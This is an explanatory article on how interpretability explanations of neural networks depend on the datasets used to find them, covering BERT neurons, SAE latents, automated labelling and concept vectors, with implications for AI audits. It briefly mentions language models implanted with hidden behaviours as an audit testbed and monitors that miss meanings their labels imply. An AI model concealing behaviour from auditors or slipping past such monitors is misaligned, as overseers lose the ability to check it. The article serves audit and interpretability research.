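# Dataset dependence of interpretability findings, and how audits can tell global explanations from local ones

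## Local, dataset-level and global explanations

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that explains how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Engineers design the network's training but do not write the rules it learns. Researchers work these out afterwards, mostly by running the network on a collection of inputs and studying the numbers it computes along the way. Their findings are short statements about parts of the network, for example that a neuron responds to song titles or that a group of components picks out the indirect object of a sentence. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, lists auditing AI systems among the possible uses of these findings.

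If a developer tells an auditor that a certain neuron detects song titles, the auditor needs to know which inputs the developer checked and whether they resemble the inputs to which the auditor will apply the claim. The developer may have used questions from a website, while the model's customers send it contracts. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) describes a neuron in BERT, a language model from 2018, that seemed to detect song titles in one set of sentences but not in another.

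### Components, and where data enters

An *activation* is the list of numbers a model computes at some internal stage for a given input. Any general statement about a model's activations is therefore a summary over inputs that somebody chose.

A *neuron* is one entry in that list. To find out what it responds to, researchers commonly run a dataset through the model, sort the inputs by the neuron's value and read the top ones, so they can only find what the dataset contains. A *direction* is a vector in the same space, and an input's score on it is the dot product of its activation with the vector. A neuron is the special case where the vector has a 1 in one position and zeros elsewhere. Researchers use data when they read the top-scoring inputs, and often earlier, when they compute the vector from examples.

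A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Each dictionary entry is a *latent*, which researchers often interpret as one feature of the model. The latents an SAE learns depend on its training data. Sharkey and colleagues call this undesirable in a method people once hoped would find the fundamental units of a network's computation. Naming a latent involves another dataset.

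A *probe* is a small classifier trained on labelled examples to predict a concept, such as whether a statement is true, from activations. It can rely on anything in those examples that happens to correlate with the label.

A *circuit* is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers think is responsible for a task. They look for it by overwriting activations during a run and seeing how the output changes, so what they find depends on the prompts they choose. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of copying activations from a run on "the capital of Italy is" into a run on "the capital of France is". Copying the components that carry the country changes the answer from Paris to Rome. The method misses components that carry the fact that the answer is a city, because both prompts share that fact and copying those components changes nothing.

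### Scope

The *scope* of an explanation is the set of inputs over which it should hold. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) defines this formally. A model T explains a network f on a region A of the input space if T has low complexity and low error against f on A. The explanation is local if A is a ball around one input x\*, meaning all inputs within some distance r of it. It is global if A is the part of the input space on which people intend to use f. Auditors can use this definition of global because it covers the inputs a model may receive and excludes strings that nobody will ever type.

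Other papers define global explanations differently. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of surveys from 2021, requires a global explanation to be valid over the complete input space. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024), a survey of interpretability for language processing, requires it to describe the mechanism for "the entire data distribution", and counts probing and mechanistic interpretability as global on that basis. This leaves open which data distribution is meant. A probe trained on film reviews may cover the whole distribution of film reviews and still be useless on contracts, so it would be global under the 2024 definition but not the 2021 one. *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation* (2022) includes an intermediate category, explanations of groups of examples such as the false positives of one class, but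 a whole dataset is a rather different sort of group.

A local explanation holds for one input or a small neighbourhood of similar inputs. A *dataset-level* explanation holds over the inputs of one dataset and may fail outside it. A global explanation holds over the whole range of inputs the model may receive. Bolukbasi and colleagues introduced the term *dataset-level* for directions, but it also applies to every component above. Any finding about a neuron, latent, probe or circuit that rests on one dataset counts as dataset-level until further evidence shows that it holds globally.

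Local explanations of language models can be very detailed. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (*Circuit Tracing*, 2025) trained a more readable stand-in for part of a model. On varied text, the largest stand-in for an 18-layer model picked the same next token (a word or piece of a word) as the original about half the time. To explain a single prompt, the researchers add back the stand-in's errors and freeze the model's attention patterns, which makes the outputs on that prompt match exactly. They compare the result to a Taylor approximation, which is accurate near one point of a function and less accurate farther away. Connections that apply across prompts, which they call global weights, were often harder to read, but the researchers used them to work out how the model adds small numbers.

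### The other meaning of "local"

In their work on BERT, Bolukbasi and colleagues use "local" to describe a concept's geometry in activation space, not an explanation of a single decision. A concept is global in their sense if there is a direction along which sentences about it become steadily more common, whatever the starting point. A dataset-level concept also has such a direction, but only within the region where the sentences of one dataset lie. A local concept is a cluster with no such direction. For example, sentences about mathematics may lie close together, so that the neighbours of "e=mc²" contain many numbers and symbols, even though no direction leads steadily to more mathematics.

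An explanation of one decision is obviously narrow in scope, but the narrow scope of a clustered concept is easy to miss. The sentences that most activate a neuron can come from a single cluster, and someone who reads them can mistake the cluster's theme for the neuron's meaning.

Bolukbasi and colleagues also estimated how common dataset-level and global directions are. They took 915 tokens, split each dataset's sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation, and checked whether a token's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. Within any single dataset, between 23 and 30 percent of neuron–token pairs passed this test. Only 1.9 percent passed in all four datasets, which is fewer than one in ten of those that passed in any one dataset. Chance does not explain the 1.9 percent, because five groups in random order would pass 1.7 percent of the time in one dataset but only about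 once in thirteen million in four independent ones. BERT does seem to have global directions, but most of the patterns in a single dataset are not global, and token frequency is a crude proxy for a concept.

### A claim about a component over a distribution

An explanation is best understood as a claim about a model component over a distribution of inputs. Without the distribution, the claim is incomplete and nobody can say what would count against it. For example, the complete version of "this neuron detects song titles" might be "over questions posted to Quora, this neuron's highest activations fall on questions about the meaning of songs". An auditor can test this narrower claim and can see immediately that it covers Quora questions, which are very different from contracts.

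The distribution is already there in the mathematics of the experiments. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, write the result of overwriting a set of components S as a difference between two averages:

E over x ~ p of [ P(y | do(h_S := h̃_S), x) ] ≠ E over x ~ p of [ P(y | x) ]

Here x is a prompt, y the output, h_S the activity of the components and h̃_S the value the researcher substitutes for it. Both averages run over prompts drawn from p. A different p defines different averages, so a result obtained under one p does not establish the result under another. In their worked example, an experimenter changes activations at one layer and the model's rate of refusing harmful requests changes with them. The experimenter can conclude that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that it also does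 so for new jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training.

Joshi and colleagues also annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence allows. One recurring pattern was generalising a finding beyond the single distribution it came from. The figure measures problems of wording and combines this pattern with others, such as causal verbs for correlational results, so it can't be used to estimate how often claims lack a stated scope.

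### What can change between the check and the use

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the distribution p of the data used to establish an explanation and the distribution q of the data to which it is applied. Here x is an input, and y indicates whether the concept is present. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) describes the standard cases.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the concept does not, so q(x) differs from p(x) while q(y | x) equals p(y | x). For example, two online platforms may have different mixes of posts, though a given post expresses the same sentiment on either one. Likewise, a sentence that names a song does so in any dataset, but datasets differ in which sentences they contain.

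The concept may instead become rarer or more common while its instances look the same, so that q(y) differs from p(y) but q(x | y) equals p(x | y). This is called prior probability shift, or prevalence shift in medicine, and it can make an explanation unreliable even if the neuron's response to every sentence is unchanged. Suppose a neuron fires on 90 percent of sentences with a song title and 1 percent of all others. If one sentence in ten has a song title, 91 percent of the sentences the neuron fires on have one. If one sentence in a thousand does, only 8 percent of the sentences it fires on have one.

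Occasionally the meaning of a label changes. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) mentions chest X-rays with patchy patterns that doctors might have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards. An explanation stated in terms of such labels becomes outdated when their meaning changes.

A change to the model differs from all of these because, after further training, the same sentence can produce different activations. Evidence about the old neuron may therefore not hold for the neuron as it is now. An auditor should at least re-run the old test on the old data, even if users still send the same inputs.

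Sampling noise can look like any of these changes. If a label fits 80 of 100 sentences in one sample, chance alone can move the figure by ten points in the next sample from the same source, so a fall to 72 on a new dataset of the same size is no evidence of shift. With 10,000 sentences in each sample, the margin shrinks to about one point. An auditor can measure this *noise floor* by repeatedly drawing random samples of equal size from the original data and recording how much they differ. Larger samples reduce only this noise, however. Bolukbasi and colleagues already had 164,246 Quora questions, and more of them would not have revealed their problem.

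### Why audits need claims about deployment

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define an *audit* as a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims by a qualified party, who can then assure others that the information is accurate or that the organisation meets the relevant standards. They want auditors of the most capable AI systems to have deep access to non-public material, including model internals. Some audits look for behaviour that a model conceals, and *AuditBench* (2026) contains 56 language models with implanted hidden behaviours for testing the tools these audits use.

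People who read an audit will use, insure or regulate the system, so they care about the inputs it will receive in deployment. Applying an explanation from a research dataset to those inputs assumes that they resemble the dataset in whatever respect the explanation depends on. That assumption may well be true, but it needs its own evidence. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers adjust the model and the software around it and users change their habits. They recommend that auditors state each finding's assumptions and validity conditions, and that the finding lapse when the assumptions stop holding. For an interpretability finding, the obvious conditions to state are the input distribution and the model version.

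### The missing theory of what generalises

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, argues that the field has no coherent theory for predicting which explanations are likely to generalize. A psychologist can generalize from a few hundred people to the extent that they represent the wider population, but a researcher who finds a circuit in the language model GPT-2 has a sample of one and no agreed population. Trott defines a model instance by its architecture, initial parameters and training data, and asks what a representative sample of such instances would be.

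It is also unclear what would make two circuits the same. Attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text) are numbered arbitrarily within a layer, so a shared number is not evidence that two heads correspond. Trott proposes five ways components of different models might correspond: function, position in the network, the point in training at which they appear, relations to other components, and the geometric region they occupy.

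Trott tested this on heads that direct attention from each token to the one just before it, using four sizes of Pythia, a family of openly released language models. Each size was trained from nine random starting points, or seeds. Trott ran the models on ten English stories at 16 stages of training and computed each head's average share of attention to the preceding token. The heads emerged at about the same time in all the models, after roughly 2 billion tokens of training. Their position in the network varied a good deal between seeds, and more between sizes. Trott acknowledges that the study doesn't establish what the heads contribute to the model's predictions.

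Trott considers the objection that interpretability may aim only to describe individual models, in which case generalising between them is irrelevant. Trott replies that the field plainly hopes for universal circuits. The objection is stronger for auditors, since an audit usually concerns particular models. Auditors need findings to transfer from one set of inputs to another within the same model, and Trott mentions prompts only in a footnote, as a further axis one could add. The heads did behave consistently from story to story, but ten English stories are a narrow test. Another objection is that automated tools could find the circuits afresh in each new model. That would spare auditors some extrapolation between models, but someone would still have to choose the prompts the tools run on.

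In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) still find no general logic that leads from interpretability results to claims about mechanisms. They stress that every such inference depends on how the researcher measured, and they advise looking for what stays the same across conditions. The coarser description is often what stays the same, since the algorithm a circuit carries out can persist while the components that carry it out change.

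Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, add that averaging over random seeds treats whatever is peculiar to one seed as noise. That may be reasonable for a scientist, but not for an auditor of one deployed model, because its peculiarities are part of what customers get. Biderman, Khan and colleagues also warn that explanations validated only on the distribution that produced them can create an illusion of understanding. They propose a stress test that shifts the data in a controlled way, preserving the supposed mechanism while breaking the shortcuts that could imitate it. For the song-title neuron, the test would use songs mentioned outside questions, and questions of the same form about other subjects.

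## Reading a neuron from the sentences that activate it most

The neuron that seemed to detect song titles is neuron 221 in BERT's final layer. Bolukbasi and colleagues found its apparent meaning by looking for something in common among the sentences that activated it most, a method called *top-activation reading*. The method takes little effort and doesn't require guessing in advance what the neuron does. Their experiment was in 2021, and researchers now more often study SAE latents and have a language model do the reading. But they still collect the activating text from some corpus, so the newer methods can have the same problem.

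### Neuron 221

The experiment used 624,712 sentences from four corpora: 164,246 questions from Quora, 58,645 Wikipedia sentences from a question-answering dataset, 203,736 sentences from Wikipedia at large, and 198,085 from online novels. BERT puts a special token at the start of every input. The researchers used the final-layer activation at that token, a list of 768 numbers, as the embedding of the whole sentence. For each direction, they kept the ten highest-scoring sentences from each corpus.

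In the Quora corpus, the top sentences for neuron 221 are questions about what a song by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash or Tears for Fears means. In the question-answering corpus, they open with a date, such as the day in 1940 when an RAF pilot rammed a German bomber. In the novels, characters take a document out of a briefcase, a business card out of a pocket and a walkie-talkie out of a coat. The model was the same for all three corpora, and each list would be convincing on its own as evidence of what the neuron detects.

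### Random directions as a control

To find out how common this is, the researchers showed annotators sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction, or a random sample. Two annotators judged whether each set had a pattern, knowing which corpus it came from but not which of the three kinds it was. Any shared property counted, whether of subject, wording or form.

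| Sentences shown | Sets | Both annotators saw a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed | Sentences fitting the pattern (mean, of ten) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% | 6.8 |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% | 6.9 |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% | 5.1 |

Training could have turned a single neuron into a detector, whereas a random direction is an arbitrary weighting of all 768 neurons, and nothing in BERT's training favours it over countless others. Yet random directions produced readable patterns as often as neurons did, and their patterns covered as many sentences. This should rarely happen if a readable pattern is good evidence of a detector. A readable pattern in a neuron's top ten sentences is therefore poor evidence that BERT uses that neuron, rather than any other direction, to represent the theme.

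The patterns also changed with the corpus. The researchers counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four corpora. That average is rough because they had only five to eight sets of top-activating sentences from each corpus, but the gap between 80 and 14 percent is too wide to be due to chance.

### A worked example in two dimensions

A made-up example shows how one direction can pick out different themes. Suppose embeddings have only two coordinates and the neuron is the first, so its direction is (1, 0). Questions lie in the upper half of the plane and encyclopedia sentences in the lower half.

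| Corpus | Sentence | Embedding | Score on (1, 0) | Score on (0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Meaning of a song | (0.9, 0.8) | 0.9 | 1.20 |
| Questions | Meaning of another song | (0.8, 0.9) | 0.8 | 1.18 |
| Questions | A recipe | (0.1, 0.7) | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| Questions | Career advice | (−0.4, 0.8) | −0.4 | 0.16 |
| Encyclopedia | Opens with a date | (0.9, −0.7) | 0.9 | 0.30 |
| Encyclopedia | Opens with another date | (0.8, −0.8) | 0.8 | 0.16 |
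| Encyclopedia | Describes a song | (0.0, −0.6) | 0.0 | −0.36 |
| Encyclopedia | Population of a town | (−0.5, −0.7) | −0.5 | −0.82 |

On the neuron's own direction, the two highest questions are about songs and the two highest encyclopedia sentences open with a date. Their scores are identical, so neither theme is a better candidate for the neuron's meaning. Someone who read only the questions would label the neuron "songs", and that label would fit every question in the table. It would fail on the encyclopedia, where the one sentence about a song scores 0, so "songs" is a dataset-level concept here.

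The tilted direction (0.8, 0.6) represents a random direction. It gives the same top two sentences in each corpus and looks just as meaningful, because the clusters happen to lie at the edge of their corpora on that side.

Merging the corpora helps on (1, 0), where the merged top four mix songs with dates, which would warn a reader that something is wrong. It doesn't help on (0.8, 0.6), where the merged top three are all questions and no dates appear. This matters for *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024), which argues that its neurons may escape the illusion because their top prompts come from the Pile, a collection of many smaller datasets. Each neuron's prompts came from at least two of those datasets. The paper concedes that the illusion could return if a neuron's strongest activations all fell in one kind of text. Reading each corpus separately avoids this problem.

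### Why the patterns appear

Part of the explanation is that the four corpora occupy separate regions of BERT's embedding space. A linear classifier trained on the embeddings could tell them apart with high accuracy, so each corpus's top sentences come from its own region. Comparing how strongly each corpus activates the neuron would often not settle which one to trust. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared pairs of corpora across all neurons, the ranges of the top ten activations overlapped in 38 percent of cases.

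Separate regions explain why the themes differ, but not why there are themes at all. For that the researchers point to the clusters described earlier: the outermost sentences in any direction tend to be neighbours with a subject in common. They tested this with a *locality score*. For each top sentence they computed its dot products with its ten nearest neighbours in the full 768-dimensional space, and compared these with the dot products among the top sentences themselves. If the top ten are simply one neighbourhood, the two histograms should look alike. The score is their overlap,

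L = Σᵢ min(h₁(i), h₂(i)) / Σᵢ max(h₁(i), h₂(i))

where h₁(i) and h₂(i) are the heights of the i-th bar in each histogram. Identical histograms score 1 and histograms with no overlap score 0.

Directions with a pattern had an average score of 0.026, compared with 0.010 for directions without one, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.0004). Within individual corpora, the difference was clear for Quora and the novels (p = 0.009 and 0.014) but not for the two Wikipedia corpora (p = 0.090 and 0.064). The researchers conclude that the patterns arise primarily from local geometry. That seems too strong, since even the higher score is close to 0, though the test does show that clustering contributes.

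A few unusual sentences also appear among the top activations of many neurons. In the Quora corpus, the 1 percent of sentences farthest from the rest account for 48 percent of all top activations. A question about a Snoop Dogg lyric is among the top sentences for 56 neurons, and one asking for songs similar to a Noel Gallagher track is among them for 40. Song questions would therefore have come up for many neurons besides neuron 221. Outliers explain only part of the illusion, though, because it persisted when the researchers left out the most distant 10 percent of sentences.

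The last proposed cause is annotator error. One annotator reported 23 patterns in 40 directions and another reported 40 patterns in 25 directions, so people differ in how readily they see a theme. This can add noise to the figures, but it can't explain the gap between top sentences and random ones, because the annotators didn't know which kind they were reading.

### Directions that hold in every corpus

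BERT does have some global directions. In the token-frequency test described earlier, 1.9 percent of neuron–token pairs showed a steady trend in all four corpora, but some of those tokens became more common along a neuron in one corpus and rarer in another. In about 1.6 percent of all pairs, the trend had the same direction in every corpus, rising in half of these pairs and falling in the other half.

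Bolukbasi and colleagues do not compare this figure with what unrelated corpora would give, but their published rates allow the calculation. If a trend in one corpus told us nothing about the others, the rates would multiply:

- rising in all four: 0.134 × 0.113 × 0.147 × 0.139 ≈ 0.03 percent
- falling in all four: 0.136 × 0.114 × 0.150 × 0.139 ≈ 0.03 percent

Together, these give an expected agreement of about 0.06 percent, and the observed agreement is about 25 times higher. The comparison is a little unfair because two of the corpora come from Wikipedia and are bound to agree. Counting those two as one source raises the expected agreement to about 0.2 percent, and the observed agreement is still eight times that.

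A word that becomes more common as a neuron's activation rises in novels may become rarer as it rises in Quora questions. Such reversals occurred in about 2 percent of the trends shared by the two Wikipedia corpora, and in 13 to 20 percent of those shared by corpora from different sources.

The tokens that changed steadily along the most neurons are mainly function words, such as "can" (120 neurons) and "is" (99). The global directions in this test are therefore mostly about grammar and style. The test offers little evidence about subjects such as deception or violence, which auditors are more likely to ask about.

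### Reading more than the top

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) attributes the BERT result to subtle *polysemanticity*, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated concepts. On that view, neuron 221 might respond to songs, dates and objects in pockets, and each corpus reveals one of them. A single label is then wrong, as it is on the geometric view, where the neuron may have no such meaning at all.

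Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, did not use a corpus. For each of 924 BERT neurons, they searched for the input vector that activates it most, without requiring that vector to be a word. These vectors produced an average activation of 42.5, while the best word in BERT's vocabulary produced 1.3, about 3 percent of that. They conclude that single neurons do not encode words. This gap is weaker evidence about a model in use, because no user can type these vectors. They also acknowledge that the vectors may be adversarial inputs, which exploit quirks of the network and carry no meaning.

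A more practical remedy is to read sentences from the whole range of activations. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) describes a vision neuron that activates most strongly on snow and more weakly on dogs. Looking only at its top activations would miss the dogs. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) examined the whole range for SAE latents in a small language model. One latent responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 25 percent of the tokens where the latent is barely active and 98 percent where its activation exceeds 5. The latent also doesn't fire on some Arabic, such as several instances of the prefix "al-", which activate a different latent.

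Reading the whole activation range shows what a latent does across one corpus, but prevalence shift can still change the resulting percentages. Arabic script makes up 0.13 percent of the model's training tokens and 81 percent of the tokens on which the latent is active. If the corpus had a tenth as much Arabic and nothing else changed, the 81 percent would fall to about 30 percent. Bricken and colleagues also want a latent's description to make sense on a diverse dataset, possibly including artificial and off-distribution examples written to test it.

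### Scoring explanations automatically

Large models have far too many neurons and latents for people to read. In OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), GPT-4 wrote an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 and then tested it by *simulation*, in which a language model receives only the explanation and some text and predicts the neuron's activation at every token. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Just over 1,000 neurons, about a third of one percent, had explanations scoring at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. OpenAI warned that even high-scoring explanations could do very poorly on out-of-distribution text because they describe a correlation, not a mechanism.

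*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduced tests that take less compute. In *detection*, the scoring model predicts whether a passage activates the latent at all. In *fuzzing*, it is given a passage with some tokens marked and predicts whether the latent activates on those tokens. Fuzzing scores agreed fairly well with human ratings (a rank correlation of 0.69), and detection scores somewhat less (0.59).

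They used these tests on more than 500 latents to compare ways of choosing the examples a language model sees when it writes an explanation. Explanations written from the top examples were concise and specific, but failed on many passages that activate the latent weakly. Explanations written from examples across the whole activation range covered more of those passages, but were sometimes too broad to be useful. Testing only on top examples would have hidden this difference. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) reports that explanation performance drops less at low activations for transcoders, which are trained to imitate a layer's computation instead of reconstructing its activations.

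Scoring on held-out text detects explanations that fit only the examples they were written from, but it cannot detect dependence on the corpus if the held-out text comes from the same corpus. In the two-dimensional example, "songs" would perfectly predict the neuron's activations on any number of new questions with the same layout. Paulo and colleagues found little difference between explanations written from the SAE's own training dataset and those written from another one, but their datasets were broad collections of mostly web text, which differ from one another much less than Quora questions differ from novels.

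van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored around 250 latents in each of two models on four corpora: the Pile, the web corpus C4, Wikipedia and computer code from GitHub. They measured how far each latent kept its score when the corpus changed, using the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between latents. A value of 1 means that every latent keeps its score. For simulation the values were 0.03 and 0.16 in the two models, and for detection 0.15 and 0.41. Average scores meanwhile barely moved: in the smaller model, mean detection stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 on all four corpora. Anyone comparing averages would have seen nothing wrong.

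These numbers are not strong evidence of corpus dependence, because the scores of individual latents are evidently too noisy with samples this small. When van der Ben and colleagues drew a new random sample of examples from the same corpus, the corresponding values were no better, lying between −0.05 and 0.18. The ten best-scoring latents on the Pile and on C4 overlapped no more than chance would predict, although both are general web text. Small samples are common. *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used benchmark for SAEs, tests each explanation on 14 passages and selects only four of them for their activation.

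High scores can also come from the way the test passages are built. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined stored fuzzing results for 500 GPT-2 latents on Neuronpedia, a public directory of latents and their labels. In 91 percent of the activating passages, the strongest activation was on the middle token. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked, without using the explanation, had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models. Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the software. If the marks on non-activating passages were random, the rule's balanced accuracy falls to 0.880, which is not clearly better than the language models'. A rule that only counts the marks reached 0.969, and this result does not depend on where the marks are.

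Chen found no sign that the language models had exploited the middle-token cue, but too few passages could have revealed it to settle the question. The explanations do carry information. On ordinary web text cut at random points, simulation by an open model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.194 with the right explanations and 0.019 with shuffled ones. The best scorer Chen tried, a commercial model, scored 0.331 and 0.013. A correlation of 0.33 is real but modest, and an auditor should ask for the shuffled figure alongside any score.

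### The same meaning in another form

A sharper test changes the text while keeping its meaning. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) applied such a test to SAE latents of Gemma 3, an open model from Google, using their published labels. Serbian uses both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a fixed rule converts one into the other without loss. Karne took 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, and native speakers checked rewordings of them. The test covered latents with labels that describe content, if they fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. Such a latent should also fire on the same sentence in any other form.

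| Form of the sentence | Misses at layer 16 | Misses at layer 53 |
|---|---|---|
| English, reworded | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Russian | 16.6% | 15.4% |
| Serbian, Latin alphabet | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic alphabet | 21.3% | 34.6% |

One latent labelled "Olympic athletes" fired on a sentence about a Polish skier in three of the four forms, but not in Serbian Cyrillic. A user could not tell this from the label. The pattern matches the likely amounts of training text, since English is the most common of the four forms on the web and Serbian Cyrillic is probably the rarest.

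The gap between English and Serbian is somewhat exaggerated because Karne chose latents that had already responded to English and Russian. That choice did not favour either Serbian alphabet, so the difference between the two alphabets, 25.6 versus 34.6 percent, is the cleaner result. It is still limited, because Karne looked only at the last token of each sentence and another latent may fire when the expected one does not. The model may then still represent the meaning, but a monitor built on the labelled latent would miss it.

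Labels can be too broad within English as well. *SAGE* (2025) describes a latent that Neuronpedia labelled as detecting contractions with "n't". In tests, "won't" and "don't" did not activate the latent, which responded only to "can't". In *SAEExplainer* (2026), text written to fit the label "third-person singular verbs" did not activate the latent, which actually responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. These cases were chosen to promote each paper's own labelling method, so they don't show how often labels fail. An auditor can run the same kind of test with little effort by writing sentences that fit a label but don't resemble the corpus it was based on, then checking whether the latent fires.

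## Naming neurons and concepts with annotated images

When annotators have marked the objects in a set of images, sometimes pixel by pixel, a program can label a neuron by comparing its activity with the marks and picking the best-matching word. For a neuron in a language model, a person or another model has to guess a theme from the passages that activate it. The dataset that supplies the marks is the *labelling dataset*. Papers often call it a "probe dataset", which is easy to confuse with the small classifiers called probes.

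In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested how much the choice of labelling dataset affects the explanation of a model. They took a ResNet18 network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene and explained it once using ADE20k (19,733 images) and once using Pascal (10,103 images). Both datasets have labels for objects and their parts. Because the model was the same, any disagreement between the explanations had to come from the images and their labels.

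### Three methods

The simplest method ignores the inside of the network. Its input is a list of the concepts in each picture, together with the class the model predicted. A logistic regression then learns to reproduce the predictions from the concepts, using a score for each class:

score = b + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …

Here cⱼ is 1 if concept j is in the picture and 0 otherwise. A penalty on the size of the weights pushes most of them to zero, and the concepts that keep large weights are the explanation. In one example, the score for "bedroom" rises by 4.2 if there is a bed and falls by 1.5 if there is a coffee table.

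Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, label individual neurons. In the networks they study, a neuron produces a map of activations across the picture. They set a threshold that only the top 0.5 percent of its activations in the whole dataset exceed, and treat the regions above it as the neuron's active area. They then compare this area with the area annotators marked for each concept, using *intersection over union*:

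IoU = (area both active and marked) / (area active, marked or both)

Both areas are totals over the dataset. A neuron whose best concept scores above 0.04 counts as a detector for that concept alone. When Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the 256 neurons of one layer, the number of distinct concepts detected fell by 80 percent. So single neurons in that network matched labels better than arbitrary directions did, unlike in BERT, where random directions gave patterns as readable as those of neurons.

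Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, looks for directions. The researcher collects pictures that show a concept, such as stripes, and a set of random pictures. A linear classifier learns to separate their activations at one layer, and its weight vector v becomes the concept's direction. TCAV then measures whether a small step along v would raise the model's score for a class, such as zebra:

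S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) is the activation for picture x, and h turns that activation into the class score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which S(x) is positive. Kim and colleagues typically repeat the procedure with 500 random sets and discard concepts whose average score does not clearly differ from 0.5.

They call the result a global explanation because it covers a whole class instead of one picture. But it depends on which concept, random and class pictures they use, so it is only a dataset-level explanation. Their significance test varies only the random pictures.

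### One classifier explained twice

The regression explained predictions of a hockey arena by the concepts grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard when it used ADE20k, but by plaything and road when it used Pascal. With Pascal, "dog" was also one of the main concepts for a corn field, which could lead an auditor to look for a fault that the ADE20k results don't suggest.

Network Dissection found 123 neurons that passed the 0.04 threshold in both datasets. Ramaswamy and colleagues report in their main text that 60 of these received very different labels. They give the count as 69 in their appendix, where the full list also has 69 entries, so the share is between 49 and 56 percent.

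| Neuron | Label from ADE20k (IoU) | Label from Pascal (IoU) |
|---|---|---|
| 454 | car (0.218) | car (0.156) |
| 386 | autobus (0.067) | bus (0.200) |
| 341 | sea (0.153) | boat (0.076) |
| 239 | pool table (0.069) | horse (0.171) |
| 257 | tent (0.042) | bus (0.279) |

Some disagreements are milder than others. A neuron that responds to the sea may well overlap with boats, but pool tables and horses are unrelated. At least 54 neurons kept the same or a similar label.

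For TCAV, Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the two directions for each of 32 fairly common concepts using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The paper gives the average as 0.078 in the text and 0.087 in the table. The 32 published values have a mean of 0.087 and a median of 0.078, so the figure in the text seems to be the median. Either figure corresponds to an angle of about 85 degrees. Two random directions in a layer of 512 neurons usually have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero, so the paired directions are related, but only very weakly.

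Each direction still predicted its concept well on held-out images from its own dataset. The AUC, the probability that an image with the concept scores higher than one without it, averaged 0.92 in ADE20k and 0.88 in Pascal.

Piratla, Heo and colleagues (2023), in *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware*, repeated the comparison for 50 scene classes. They ranked 730 concepts by importance and divided each rank by the number of concepts. Under TCAV, a concept's normalized rank differed by 0.41 on average between the two datasets. Two unrelated rankings would differ by about 0.33 on average, or by up to 0.5 for concepts at the top of one of them, so 0.41 is very little agreement. A regression on the human labels, which doesn't use concept directions, also gave 0.41, so unstable directions cannot be the only reason the explanations disagree.

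### How nearly perpendicular directions can both work

A classifier looks for whatever separates the pictures it is given, and this depends on everything else that varies in them. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and a sofa raises both activations by 1. In the first dataset, other things in the pictures make the first neuron vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 and the second with 2.5. If these variations are normal and independent, the best linear classifier weights each neuron by the sofa's effect divided by the variance. The weights are 1/0.25 = 4 and 1/6.25 = 0.16. In the second dataset the variations are the other way round, and so are the weights. The cosine similarity is

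(4 × 0.16 + 0.16 × 4) / (4² + 0.16²) ≈ 0.08

Each direction has an AUC of about 0.93 on its own dataset, close to the real results, but only 0.62 on the other. The sofa has exactly the same effect on the network in both datasets.

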